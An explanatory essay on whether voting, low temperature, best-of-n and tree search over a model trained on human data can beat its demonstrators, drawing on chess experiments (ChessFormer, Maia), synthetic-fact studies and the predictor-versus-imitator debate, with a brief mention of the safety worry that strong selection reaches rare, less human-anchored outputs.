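# Whether selecting from a model trained on human data can yield superhuman solutions

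## What does it mean to select from a prior trained on human data?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples to produce more of the same kind of thing, such as prose, program code or chess moves. The language models now in wide use first learned from human text to predict what a person would write next. A user can draw a hundred answers from such a model and keep the best, which may beat what most people would have given, or even what anyone has given. Selection may therefore exceed the limit that human performance seems to set for a model trained this way. Engineers care about this because it is a simple way to get better results from an existing model. It also matters for AI safety, where some people argue that the human origin of the data is reassuring.

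### The prior

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output $x$, made up of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, is the product of these:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Sampling means picking the next token at random according to its probability, appending it, and repeating until an end token is picked. This is the same as drawing a whole output from $p$, as Karan and Du note in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). A model trained on game records can work the same way, with moves as tokens.

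The prior is the distribution $p$ before any selection. A base model is a model that has had only this training in prediction. The people whose behaviour is in the data are called demonstrators, and there are usually many of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues stress in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) that such a model imitates the group rather than any one person in it. If four people in ten would answer a question one way, a model that has learned its data perfectly gives that answer a probability of 0.4.

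Suppose a haulage firm trains a model on delivery routes its dispatchers have drawn up, then asks it for a route through a particular set of towns. Only five answers are possible, and each has a quality score out of 100 that the model is never given.

| Route | First leg | Probability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | 0.40 | 70 |
| B | south | 0.25 | 50 |
| C | south | 0.20 | 40 |
| D | south | 0.14 | 30 |
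| E | north | 0.01 | 100 |

Suppose also that the dispatchers are all equally skilled and equally erratic, so that the table describes each of them as well as the group. Each dispatcher then scores 53.7 on average, and so does a single sample from the model. Route A is the mode, the most likely output. Route E is in the tail, among the outputs that are very unlikely under the prior.

### Voting and temperature

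Selection is any procedure that draws candidates from the prior and keeps some of them. The simplest is majority voting, in which the user draws many answers and returns the most common one. Out of 100 draws, about 40 will be A and 25 will be B, so A usually wins. With more draws, A becomes almost certain to win and the score settles at 70. Route E gets about one vote in 100 and loses. Majority voting doesn't require anyone to measure the quality of the answers. When answers include reasoning, as in mathematics, the vote counts only the final answers, so two differently worded solutions with the same result count as votes for the same answer.

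Temperature gets to much the same place by changing the odds before the draw. At temperature $\tau$, an option with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of one leaves the prior unchanged, which is why *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) treats sampling at that setting as the measure of a model's raw capability. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability in the table to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to one. A's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.81, the average score rises to 65.5, and E's probability falls to about one in three million. At zero, the answer is always A. Temperatures above one flatten the distribution. At two, E comes up almost 5% of the time, but the average score falls to 52.8.

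That calculation applies temperature to whole routes, but language models apply it to one token at a time, which can give very different results. Suppose the model first picks a direction and then the rest of the route. The southern routes together have a probability of 0.59 and the northern ones 0.41, so a temperature of 0.25 at this first step cuts the chance of going north to 0.19 and makes route A less likely too. At a temperature of zero, the model always goes south and ends up with route B, which scores 50, worse than an ordinary sample. Karan and Du proved that the two kinds of sharpening differ in general, and proposed a slower sampling method that aims to sharpen whole outputs.

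The cruder token-by-token version still often does well on real problems. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested it on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Switching from ordinary sampling to a temperature of 0.25 raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, from 39.0% to 63.1% without further training. Many of the right answers were already the model's most likely ones, but ordinary sampling had been missing them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the same change raised accuracy only from 28.6% to 31.4%.

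### Best-of-n and tree search

In best-of-n, the user draws $n$ outputs, scores each with a judge, and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge may be a test suite for a program, a proof checker, a person, or a learned reward model (a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer or whether it is correct).

Suppose the judge in the example reads the quality column without error. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws is E is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 5% for five draws, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. With five draws, best-of-n therefore behaves much like a vote and returns A about 88% of the time. With three hundred, it nearly always returns E. Knowing only that a system "used best-of-n" is not enough to tell which of these happened.

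The choice of judge matters as much as the number of draws. Talwar and colleagues also ran best-of-n using the model's own probability, averaged over tokens, as the score. The Qwen base model reached 67.2% on MATH500, slightly higher than with low temperature alone. But this kind of judge can only push selection towards the mode, and it would rank route E last of the five. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) classes majority voting as best-of-n with a count as the score, and the same limit applies. Selecting E requires information about quality that the prior's probabilities do not contain. The judge must also be accurate, because a large $n$ turns up answers that it overrates as well as good ones.

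Tree search uses the judge before an output is finished. The program builds the output in steps, scores the partial versions, and puts its remaining effort into extending the promising ones. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods. In the example, a judge might estimate how well routes turn out, on average, after each first leg. Northern routes average 70.7 and southern ones 41.9, so the search makes all its later draws from northern routes, and E turns up once in 41 draws instead of once in 100.

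That saving is modest because the route has only two steps. If an answer needs ten steps and the prior gets each one right one time in ten, a user drawing whole answers would need ten billion draws on average to get a good one. A search that recognised each right step when it came would need about a hundred draws of single steps. The saving depends on recognising those steps, and judging half an answer is often harder than judging a finished one. Go suits tree search well because a game divides naturally into moves and ends in a clear win or loss, as Welleck and colleagues observe, but most writing has neither natural steps nor a clear outcome.

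### The mode and the tail

A user of the routing model can therefore beat a typical sample in two ways. Choosing the mode raises the score from 53.7 to 70, and finding the good answer in the tail raises it to 100. Published results often report both as better performance, although they require different evidence.

Moving to the mode removes errors. *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives a general reason to expect this to help. If a model's probabilities track human writing well, its likelier outputs should look more human and people should rate them higher. This fails when most people make the same mistake, because the mistake is then the mode. Even a successful vote may not beat every demonstrator. If one dispatcher in the firm always wrote route A, voting would only match that person. To show that a model has outperformed all its demonstrators in this way, a researcher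 has to know how good the best one was.

With long outputs, the mode can be very different from a typical output. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, though nobody would expect to see it. Similarly, one study they cite found that a translation system's most likely output was often empty. The mode is usually a sensible target for final answers and game moves, but it may not be for whole essays.

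Evidence about the tail has to be of a different kind. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied chess models that played better than the people in their data, and they warn that removing errors does not show that a model can devise what a human expert could not. Showing that requires an answer better than any that people had found and a judge good enough to confirm that it is better. Whoever produces the answer should also report how many draws it took. Route E is an easy case, since each dispatcher would write it once in a hundred attempts. In the cases of real interest, no demonstrator ever gave the answer, and the model gives it some small probability only because it generalises from the answers they did give. The amount of probability the model gives such answers, which Chen, Huang and colleagues call its coverage in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), determines whether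 any practical number of draws will find one.

The difference also matters for safety. Dispatchers often write route A, so anyone comfortable letting them plan deliveries has some reason to be comfortable with A. Route E has much less human practice behind it. A search that can reach route E can also reach other equally rare outputs, including harmful ones, if the judge scores them highly.

### Two claims to test

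The first claim, the imitation cap, is that a model trained to imitate people cannot do better than those people. Zhang and colleagues present it as the natural assumption, then argue against it. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, hold a qualified version. They write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and inventions lie outside existing human data.

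According to the anchoring argument, outputs drawn from a human-trained prior stay near typical human behaviour even after selection, so a strong output should be about as safe as the work of a capable person. The main worry, stated in the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is that taking the best of many samples makes the chosen actions more powerful and also less likely under the prior, which may make them more dangerous.

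### Why clean tests are rare

Both claims concern models that learned from human data, but few current models learned from that alone. Chen and colleagues write that models are usually trained first on prediction and then trained further, typically with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check of correctness, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), this kind of training largely defines the current frontier of reasoning in language models.

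Such a model has a good deal of selection built into it before anyone draws a sample. In the standard form of the method, which includes a penalty for leaving the prior, the ideal end point is

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Put the quality scores in for $r$, with $\beta$ at 10, and route E goes from a probability of 0.01 to 0.31. Someone who then sampled the routing model a few times and got E might credit the dispatchers' data, when it was the judge that had made E common. Real training only approximates this end point, and it cannot reinforce E until a sample of E turns up. But the difficulty of assigning credit is real for nearly every prominent result.

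The cleaner evidence comes from models trained only to predict, such as the chess models of Zhang and colleagues and base models like the Qwen one above. The experiments of Talwar and colleagues hint at how much later training matters. They also tested the same Qwen model after further training as an assistant. It scored 73.1% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling, and lowering the temperature added only 2.3 points, compared with 24.1 for the base model. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra training had already moved most of the available probability onto the right answers.

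## Why expect an imitator to stop at human level, and where does that reasoning fail?

The imitation cap sounds like common sense, and under certain conditions it is also a theorem. Zhang and colleagues prove it as Proposition 1 of their paper. Suppose $k$ experts answer questions of some kind. Given a question $x$, expert $i$ gives the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Each answer in the data comes from an expert picked at random, with equal chances for all. A model that fits unlimited data of this kind perfectly ends up with the average of the experts' distributions:

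$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Every answer earns some reward, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of anyone who answers according to $f$. To work it out, multiply the reward of each possible answer by its probability and add up the results. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards too:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

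An average is never higher than the largest number in it, so the model can at most match the best expert. It does that only if all the experts are equally good.

Suppose the haulage firm now has three dispatchers with different strengths. The table gives each dispatcher's chance of planning a good route in each region. Customers ask for the three regions equally often.

| | Coast | Hills | City | All regions |
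|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Omar | 30% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Lena | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Model | 50% | 50% | 40% | 47% |

The model does better than Lena and worse than Ruth or Omar. More data or a bigger network would not help, because perfect imitation gives 47%.

The proof makes strong assumptions. All three dispatchers must plan routes for the same regions equally often, and customers' requests must resemble those in the records. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second assumption fails even in chess, where most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique. The user must also sample from the model without changing its temperature, since lowering it can make the model outperform the best expert.

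Proposition 1 also covers only the average score of a single draw, not the best of several. With five draws and a judge who recognises a good route, the model in the table succeeds 95% of the time. Ruth, given five independent tries at each route and the same judge, succeeds 89% of the time. The model does better because its draws include the habits of whoever knows the region, while Ruth has only her own habits to draw on in every try.

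### People write more about what they know

Dispatchers rarely divide their work at random. Suppose Ruth planned 80% of the coastal routes in the records, Omar 80% of the hill routes and Lena 80% of the city routes, and the other two split the rest in each region. A perfect imitator now plans a good route 78% of the time on the coast (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), 78% in the hills and 54% in the city. With ordinary sampling and one draw per request, it averages 70%, far above anyone in the firm.

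Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, a name that has nothing to do with drawing several candidates and keeping one. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, they prove in their Theorem 2.1 that a model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is the average reward of expert $a$ on input $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the data on $x$ that $a$ wrote. The product is positive wherever the better expert also wrote more of the data. With only Ruth and Omar, the coast and the hills, and the same 80/20 split, Ruth leads on the coast by 0.6 in skill and by 0.6 in share of the data, so the product is 0.36. In the hills Omar leads by the same amounts, so both differences are negative and their product is again 0.36. The condition holds, and the model's 78% is higher than the 60% that each expert averages over the two regions.

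The model's advantage over $a$ is the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_b(x) - r_a(x))$, so it gains on $a$ only where $b$ is better and has written some of the data. Its advantage over $b$ is the same expression with $a$ and $b$ swapped. For the model to beat both, both advantages must be positive, and adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Ruth were right 90% of the time everywhere, Omar were right 50% of the time, and Ruth wrote 80% of the records, the formula would give a healthy 0.24. The model would still score only 82%, below Ruth's 90%, because Omar's routes would lower its score. The model can also do worse than every dispatcher. If each of the three supplied only 10% of the routes in their own best region, the model would average 35%.

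To test the idea, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata and had a language model invent new names for everything in it, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. The world had about 25,000 entities, such as people and countries, and 54,500 facts connecting them, which they sorted into 5,000 clusters as fields of expertise. Each simulated expert knew 1% of the facts in one set of runs and 10% in another, and held false beliefs about the rest. The experts wrote a million paragraphs, which the researchers used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

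A parameter $\alpha$ set how closely the experts kept to their fields. An expert who is right about a fraction $s$ of a cluster writes down each of its facts with probability $\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knows nothing about a cluster never writes about it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, that expert writes down one in five of their beliefs about it, so false statements can far outnumber true ones when few experts know the cluster. If 1% of the experts know a cluster perfectly and the rest know nothing about it, only about 5% of the statements about it are true at $\alpha = 0.8$, compared with about half at $\alpha = 0.99$.

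Accuracy rose consistently as $\alpha$ went from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, the model got nearly every fact right, though no expert knew more than a tenth of them. Voting probably explains some of this. The researchers took the model's likeliest answer by default and generated the false beliefs at random, so votes for the right answer would have added up while votes for wrong answers were split. Real misconceptions are often shared, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. When they are, only the experts' greater share of the text can help.

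Skill selection mainly makes a model broad. If Ruth wrote every coastal route, Omar every hill route and Lena every city route, the model would reach 80% overall but only equal Ruth on the coast. A chatbot that matches a cryptographer when discussing cryptography and a lawyer when discussing international law outdoes both overall, without exceeding either in their own field.

### Questions that no single expert could answer

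Somebody in the data could answer each of those questions. Abreu and colleagues also tried questions that no expert could answer alone and that never appeared in training. An example is what award the screenwriter of a certain film received, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows what that writer won. They call this a two-hop question and the ability to answer it skill generalization.

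For this harder task they used a one-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Each expert now knew a single cluster and wrote only true statements. The training data was six million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-hop examples to teach the model the format. Each of these examples stayed within one expert's field, while all the test questions crossed from one field to another.

The model answered 34% of the two-hop questions correctly. Shortcuts that involve no reasoning, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, get about 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-hop examples made no difference. The model answered almost every single-fact question correctly, but it usually failed to combine the facts.

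Letting the model write down the screenwriter's name before giving the award raised its score above 60%. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns generalization back into skill selection, because the model now answers two ordinary questions in a row, each of which some expert could have answered. A model that reasons in writing can therefore go beyond what any one person in the data knew, using only steps that someone in the data could have taken.

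A model trained on prediction may learn to combine facts because, according to the paper, neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. A model could memorise each two-hop example separately, which takes one entry per example. Or it could store the single facts and a rule for chaining them, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed number for the rule. Once the examples outnumber the facts by more than that fixed number, chaining is simpler, and it also works for pairs of facts that no expert ever put together. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so chaining was probably the simpler solution, and accuracy rose as the researchers added examples. But a model that had learned the rule would have scored much higher than 34%, so any preference for simplicity was weak.

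Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, presumably meaning an ability that nobody in the data had and that no combination of existing skills provides. Every correct answer in their experiments followed from facts that some expert had already written down. A surprising new proof could turn out to be a combination of known steps, so it may be hard in practice to tell discovery from generalization.

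### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Proposition 1 treats what people wrote as a measure of what they can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt this in the forum post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of characters, and cryptographers design such functions to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone can therefore write the page, but a model reading from left to right sees each hash before its text, so it would have to reverse the hash to predict the text.

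In the results section of a scientific paper, the writer copied down what the experiment showed, but the model has to predict it. The internet also contains games between chess engines, which play far better than the people who posted the games.

None of this contradicts the averaging proof. The $f_i$ in the proof describe what follows each input in the data, which can be much better than what the writer would have produced given only that input. By this measure, the person who posted the hashes reverses every one of them correctly. The proof therefore limits the imitator to the quality of the text, which may come from a laboratory or a chess engine.

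Yudkowsky's conclusion was narrower than some readers thought. In the comments, he explained that he was arguing against the belief that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the text, and restated his claim as "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that human intelligence does not cap the model but objected to reasoning from the difficulty of the task. Offering a person a million dollars to prove a famously hard theorem in five minutes does not make them any smarter. Models also have limited resources, and one that could gain almost nothing by trying to reverse hashes would use its capacity elsewhere.

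Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which the player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without breaking the encryption.

Christiano accepted that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that, in the limit, such a system would become much smarter than people, but he asked how a model does its most useful thinking before it reaches that limit. It might work out what will happen and use that to predict what a person would write, or it might predict the steps of a person's reasoning and reach a good answer because the steps are good. He proposed comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with its prediction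 of a person thinking the story through step by step. If the second forecast is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He guessed that each method would do better in some respects, and that copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

The two-hop experiment is a small version of that comparison. The model did much better when it wrote out the intermediate step, as a person might, than when it had to answer directly. Someone who relies on a model's reasoning being humanlike has more reason to do so if the model writes out its steps, although this result comes from a small model and invented facts.

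### Are models better than people at prediction?

Language models predict the next token of ordinary web text better than people do, and did even when the models were small. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% correct, while GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, still beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

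The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it came from people being unfamiliar with tokens, or from something similar. They also cite a study of a podcast transcript in which a group of 50 people reached 28% accuracy and GPT-2 reached 36%.

Training rewards models for putting accurate probabilities on all the possible next tokens, not just for guessing the most likely one. The usual measure of this is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people saw two candidates at a time and rated how confident they were in each. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers estimated that people had a higher perplexity than the smallest version of GPT-2.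 This evidence is weaker than that from the guessing game, because the method penalizes people who are bad at stating probabilities, even if they are good at language, and some participants found the scoring hard to follow.

The gap between language models and people at predicting text has since widened. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that current models predict text so much better than readers do that they have become worse tools for studying how people read. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also tended to better explain how long people spend on each word. Among the stronger models since then, the reverse has been true, because they easily predict many words that slow human readers down.

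Oh and Linzen attribute this mostly to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion and forgets much less. Given a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", which many readers could not. Models also keep near-perfect track of everything earlier in the text, such as a minor character last mentioned a hundred pages ago. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for this explanation as preliminary, but if the explanation is right, superhuman prediction reflects how much a model remembers more than how well it reasons. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same reservation about Shlegeris and colleagues' results, and adds that a model can predict the next token better than people do and still plan poorly.

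### Does better prediction mean better output?

A better predictor need not plan better routes. In the first example, where everyone planned routes for every region equally often, the perfect imitator is the best possible predictor of what the firm's records contain for each region. It predicts them better than Ruth would by assuming that everyone plans as she does. Yet it plans worse routes than Ruth, because it makes mistakes as often as the dispatchers did. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays someone well enough to make that person's errors, without being equally prone to error herself. A user who only samples from the model still gets the imitated errors.

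GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones. Much of a model's capacity therefore goes into details that help it predict the next token but do little for coherence.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that errors accumulate over long outputs. During training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates, it predicts from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes that people wouldn't make. If each token has a probability $e$ of going wrong, an output of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token output is correct 37% of the time and a five-thousand-token output less than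 1% of the time. Halving the error rate only roughly doubles the length the model can generate with the same chance of being correct.

The formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Other commenters replied that models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, particularly when they reason in writing or get a second prompt to check their work. Models can now remain coherent over much longer outputs than they could in 2023, so the formula was a poor guide to their limits. Still, predicting the next token well does not by itself guarantee that the thousandth token will be good.

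Prompting, like selection, can bring out ability that ordinary sampling hides. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an earlier model trained on sequences of actions paired with a measure of how well they turned out. When researchers prompted it for a high score, it could outperform the best sequence in its training data. A simpler version would work at the haulage firm if the records accurately marked each route as good or bad before describing it. A perfect imitator prompted for a good coastal route would then produce one every time, whereas Ruth does so nine times in ten.

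## Can averaging many imperfect people beat the best of them?

A user can often get rid of imitated errors by lowering the temperature, without knowing which answers are good. This works when people agree more on right answers than on wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a beginner playing chess in front of an auditorium of weak players, who all shout out the move they would make. Each of them blunders now and then, but seldom when most of the others do. A beginner who always plays the loudest suggestion will therefore play better than anyone in the audience.

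### When does a vote help?

Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each of them independently has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. With more than two options, voters can be much less accurate and still choose correctly as a group. If 30% of them give the right answer and the other 70% scatter over many wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes.

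The voters must make their mistakes independently, though. Suppose the question contains a trap that always catches the same 60 of the 101 people and no one else. Someone picked at random is right 41% of the time, but the majority is always wrong. Even a weak correlation makes the majority much less accurate. If the correlation between whether any two people are right is only 0.1, the 101 votes carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the majority is right about 73% of the time instead of 98%.

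Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether voting will help. Suppose a crowd's members are right 60% of the time on average. Voting gets every question right if 60% of the crowd picks the right answer each time, but it gains nothing if the crowd is unanimous on every question, because the vote then scores the same 60% as each member.

### Low temperature as a vote

A perfect imitator gives each answer with the demonstrators' average probability, which is the share of the vote that answer would get if every demonstrator voted many times. At temperature zero, the imitator therefore returns the winner of this vote.

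Zhang and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some positive threshold if and only if always choosing the mode earns a higher average reward than that expert does. The proof uses the fact that the model's average reward smoothly approaches the mode's as the temperature falls. If the mode's reward is strictly higher than the best expert's, the model therefore overtakes that expert before the temperature reaches zero.

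Two further propositions describe cases in which the mode is sure to be better. Proposition 3 covers a single expert who gives the best answer some of the time and otherwise guesses. For example, a chess player with 30 legal moves, one of them best, might see the best move one time in ten and otherwise pick any of the 30 at random. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 0.13, and every other move has a probability of 0.03. An ordinary sample from a perfect imitator is right 13% of the time, like the player. At a temperature of zero, the imitator always picks the most probable move, so it is always right. This works with only one player because the player's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

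In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else. With ten such specialists and 30 legal moves, one specialist knows the best move in any given position and the other nine guess. The imitator learns their average, which again gives the best move a probability of 0.13 and each other move 0.03. At a temperature of zero, it therefore plays perfectly in all ten areas, while each specialist still guesses in nine. The only further requirement for beating every specialist is that the test covers more than one area, since nobody can beat a perfect specialist within the specialty.

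Both proofs assume that wrong answers are spread evenly over all the options. If the nine non-specialists instead play the same tempting bad move half the time and guess otherwise, the bad move has a probability of about 0.47 and the best move about 0.12. Lowering the temperature then makes the model play the bad move every time, which is worse than sampling normally. The theorems don't establish how people's mistakes are distributed in practice, and chess is a good place to test this.

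### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained several small chess models, called ChessFormer, on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The similarly named architecture in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is a different system. Zhang's team started with about a billion human games from 2023. For each model, they kept only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and they named the model after its cap. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the average on Lichess is around 1500. Because of the caps, the researchers knew how good the best players in the training data were.

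Each model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters. It was trained on games written as text to predict the next character. The text included only the moves and the result, not the board, the rules, the players' ratings or any score for individual moves. To play, the model had to write a legal move after the text of the game so far, and it lost if it failed five times in a row.

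For each rating, a model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The researchers had rated those levels by playing them against established bots on Lichess. They repeated the test at temperatures from 0.001 (practically zero) to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer to 1450. Even at 1450, it would score about 93% against the best players in its training data. At higher temperatures, neither model exceeded the rating cap on its training data, which fits the proof that a model that imitates experts and samples normally cannot beat the best of them. ChessFormer 1500 played only about as well as the people it learned from, even at low temperature.

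The ratings are somewhat indirect because they depend on Stockfish's ratings, which come from games against other bots. Those Stockfish ratings have a stated uncertainty of about 45 to 60 points. An error of that size could noticeably change ChessFormer 1300's 200-point gain but could hardly explain a gain of 450 points.

ChessFormer's gains appeared even though it also differs from the voting in the theorems in two ways. First, nearly every middle-game position is new, so no crowd has voted on it, and the network has to estimate what a crowd would play by generalising from similar positions. Second, the network writes each move one character at a time, so a low temperature can miss the crowd's first choice, as happened with the southern delivery routes.

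### Fewer blunders, not new ideas

To see where the extra strength came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and another 100 at 0.75, then used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each alternative.

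| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain from the lowest temperature was 2.15 percentage points per move, but there was little change in most positions and a gain of more than five points in some. This is what we would expect if a weak player plays reasonably for most of a game and then loses it with one bad move. In one of the paper's examples, Black's rook must move to a particular square or Black loses a lot of material. At higher temperatures the model sometimes plays a different move, and as the temperature falls it settles on the right one.

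The resulting player is steady but far from brilliant. Even at its best, ChessFormer 1000 did not play Stockfish's top move 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this removal of errors denoising. They warn that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and they note that they have not shown any new ability to reason abstractly.

Their method could hardly have shown either. At a temperature near zero, the model plays roughly the move it predicts weak players would play most often. A game of such moves may be better than any 1000-rated player has managed, because nobody at that level picks the sensible move every time. But the model won't choose a strong move that hardly any of them would consider.

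### Why did the 1500 model gain nothing?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Voting can remove random mistakes but cannot supply knowledge that most voters lack.

If so, players in the higher-rated data should disagree less. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, adjusted for the number of legal moves. In a position with $m$ legal moves, where a share $p_i$ of players chose move $i$, it is

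$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The result is zero if everyone plays the same move and one if all legal moves are equally popular. They sampled a million games from each dataset and averaged the entropy over positions that appeared more than 100 times. The average was highest in the games capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Only openings, the start of the middlegame and endgames come up often enough to measure, and players may agree on an opening because they have memorised it. Entropy also falls when more people find the right move, so it doesn't measure how many of the remaining mistakes are shared. All three models seem to have ended up near 1500, which might be the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board. Training a much larger network on the same games would help distinguish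 these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues varied disagreement directly in a small simulation. Five simulated experts each used a distorted version of the correct rule to sort random data points into ten classes, and the researchers trained a simple model on their answers. The model beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

Abreu and colleagues ran a similar test with language, in the fictional world they used to study skill selection. They gave each of 100 simulated experts the truth about a random 20% of the facts and a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. GPT-2, trained on ten million paragraphs by these experts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of one, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Low temperature helped because about 20 experts were right about a typical fact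 while the other 80 were split among different false beliefs, which made the correct answer the most common one.

This time the result depended on having many experts. An expert who held a false belief repeated it in every paragraph, so a perfect imitator of one expert would have scored 20% at any temperature. The player in Proposition 3, by contrast, guessed afresh each time. Real people make both kinds of mistake. A chess player may miss a threat through haste and see it on another day, or may never have learned the pattern. Many others at the same level probably haven't learned it either, and then voting doesn't remove the mistake.

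### Imitating stronger players

The idea for ChessFormer came from Maia, an earlier family of chess models. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine networks, each trained on Lichess games between players in a narrow band of ratings, from 1100 to 1900. The models do not look ahead, and they are meant to make the moves that people in their band would make. Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

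That committee plays well for its level. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100 a Lichess rating of 1487 at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, and 1510 in slower games. But Maia 1900 has a blitz rating of only 1686, more than 200 points below the people it imitates. It is only about 200 points stronger than Maia 1100, even though the players it learned from are about 800 points stronger than Maia 1100's.

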